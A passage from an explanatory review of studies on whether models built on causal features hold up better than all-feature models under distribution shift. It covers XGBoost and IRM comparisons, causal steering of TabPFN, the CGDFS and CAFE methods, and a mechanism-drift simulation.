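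The accuracy results are partly consistent with the argument about proxies, which doesn't depend on the theorem. The table shows average accuracy in new settings for the eight datasets.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
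| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Group DRO trains a model to do well in the setting where it currently does worst. Every method was more accurate with all the features than with only the clear causes, by 2.7 to 7.1 percentage points. But three of the five did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all of them, so adding every available column isn't always best. These figures are averages over five random configurations of each method, without tuning, so differences of about a point mean little.

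IRM was about 12 points less accurate than XGBoost with all the features. The researchers' slides for ICLR 2026, *When Shifts Happen*, also show an ordinary neural network scoring 80.9% in new settings, compared with 65.5% for IRM.

### Steering a model towards causes

Some studies from 2026 find an advantage for causal information. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) give a causal graph to TabPFN, a neural network that reads a whole table at once. TabPFN's attention scores determine how strongly each feature contributes to a prediction. Li and colleagues add a bonus to the scores of chosen features, without retraining the network or removing any inputs.

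They tested this on 144 artificial causal models in which they could control the shift. Steering raised the AUROC by 0.011 on average. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it, so the gain is about one more correctly ranked pair in 90. The gain rose to 0.029 when the data used to set the strength of the bonus had the same kind of shift as the test data. A random graph gave no gain, which suggests the improvement came from the causal information.

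Favoring the outcome's direct and indirect causes worked best when the relations between non-causal features and the outcome no longer held. When only the distribution of the features changed, favoring the Markov boundary worked better, because its non-causal members still carried valid information about the outcome. The breathlessness scores in the asbestos example follow the same pattern.

Li and colleagues also tested steering on two datasets from a Swiss center for spinal cord injuries. One covers hospital-acquired pressure injuries among 250 patients, and the other covers 266 operations on pressure injuries. Steering gave no reliable improvement on these datasets when the researchers chose its strength without using the test data. They attribute this to the size of the datasets and the kind of shift, since the patients differed somewhat between the training and test groups but the relation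 between the features and the outcome seemed stable.

In the same data, the 34 features in the estimated Markov boundary for length of stay after surgery explained 74.6% of the variance, compared with 77.9% for all 87 features. For a further pressure injury as a complication, the boundary features did slightly better than the full set, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.752. All the patients came from one center, so these results don't show whether either model would work in another hospital.

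### Selecting and building features for stability

In *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use causal ideas as a preference rather than a strict rule. Their method, CGDFS, looks for features that give a low average error and a similar error in every training setting. It samples many sets of features, favoring those that score well on both, and keeps the features that appear most often. Results from invariant causal prediction influence which sets it considers but don't rule any out.

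The tests of CGDFS used 12 datasets, with settings created by splitting the data or altering groups of features. Every selection method had to choose the same number of features. CGDFS had the best result on all 12 datasets, and invariant causal prediction came second each time, ahead of random-forest importance, Lasso and four other methods. On the six regression datasets, the mean squared error of CGDFS was 6% to 8% lower than that of invariant causal prediction.

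This is some of the best evidence that stability is a better basis than importance for choosing a limited number of features. But the comparison doesn't include a model with all the features, so it can't contradict Nastl and Hardt. Causal reasoning may also contribute little to the advantage, since CGDFS remained competitive when the researchers removed the part based on invariant causal prediction.

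A second method, from an overlapping team, builds new features instead of selecting existing ones. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) first learns a causal graph and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. A program then combines features, for example by multiplying two of them, and gets an extra reward if useful combinations include causes. The program can still use the other features.

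Researchers tested CAFE, which uses causal guidance to build features, on US census data. They trained models on California data and tested them in Texas and Ohio, then trained on 2014 data and tested on 2018 data. CAFE kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance. A similar method without causal guidance did worse than the unaltered features in two of the three tests, which suggests that feature combinations based on correlations may fit one state closely but fail in another.

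The percentages compare CAFE with itself, so they don't show how accurate it was. A control experiment gives better evidence that the graph mattered. Causal grouping improved performance by 5% to 12% over random groups of the same size, while grouping by correlation improved it by 2% to 6%. These gains are for overall performance, not specifically for performance after a shift.

### When the outcome's own mechanism changes

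All the arguments for causal features assume that the causes keep producing the outcome in the same way. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, examined what happens when this assumption fails. They trained XGBoost on a survey about mental health in the technology industry to predict whether a respondent had sought treatment. They then learned a causal graph from the survey, fitted an equation to each variable, and used the equations to generate artificial respondents.

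This let them weaken one relation at a time, by up to 50%, while leaving the rest unchanged. They did this for the five features with the highest SHAP importance and counted the classifier as failing when its precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) stayed below 70%.

| Feature | SHAP importance | Weakening at which the classifier failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health interferes with work | 2.06 | 28% |
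| Family history | 0.34 | none up to 50% |
| Care options | 0.29 | none up to 50% |
| Benefits | 0.28 | none up to 50% |
| Seeking help | 0.23 | none up to 50% |

Lafrance and colleagues conclude that a feature's high SHAP rank doesn't show whether a change in its mechanism will make the classifier fail. This holds for the features ranked second to fifth, where such changes caused no failure. But changing the top-ranked feature's mechanism did cause one, and that feature's SHAP score was six times the next highest, so an analyst who looked at the scores as well as the ranks would have picked it out. The experiment also left out the 17 lower-ranked features, any of which might have mattered more than its score suggests.

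The 28% failure point is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the simulation 50 times for the top feature, it mostly fell between 21% and 44%. It changed little when they used other causal graphs, including one with a deliberately implausible arrow.

In the learned graph, interference with work is a direct cause of seeking treatment, so a model restricted to causal parents would have relied on the same weakened relation. Standard monitoring did not reliably detect the change, because the distribution of survey answers stayed the same and only their relation to treatment changed. Someone would have had to wait to learn who sought treatment before noticing the problem.

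### Which shifts have researchers tested?

The studies seem to disagree partly because they test different changes and compare different things.

| Study | What changed | Comparison with the original full set of features | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nastl and Hardt | natural differences between groups and places | yes | all features best in 16 of 16 tasks |
| Li and colleagues, artificial data | distributions or non-causal relations, by design | yes | small gain from favoring causes or the boundary |
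| Malarkkan and colleagues, CGDFS | distributions of features, by design | no | stable features beat those chosen by importance |
| Malarkkan and colleagues, CAFE | state or year of census data | yes | building features without causal guidance can do harm |
| Lafrance and colleagues | strength of one feature's effect, by design | no | the classifier failed for one of five features |

Favoring causes over other predictors has shown the clearest gains on artificial data in which researchers deliberately broke the non-causal relations. Natural differences between settings usually change several things at once, including hidden causes and sometimes how the outcome is produced. A model can then predict better if it also uses effects of the outcome and proxies for hidden variables.

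An analyst with data from several settings can measure how well each candidate set of features holds up by training on all but one setting and testing on the one left out. Ploddi and colleagues describe two versions of this method that need no causal graph. De Jong and colleagues add features step by step and penalize models that don't carry over to the group left out. Reps and colleagues trained models on five healthcare databases, combined models from four of them at a time, and tested the combination on the fifth. The combined models ranked patients in the new database better, but their predicted probabilities still didn't match how often the outcome occurred very well.
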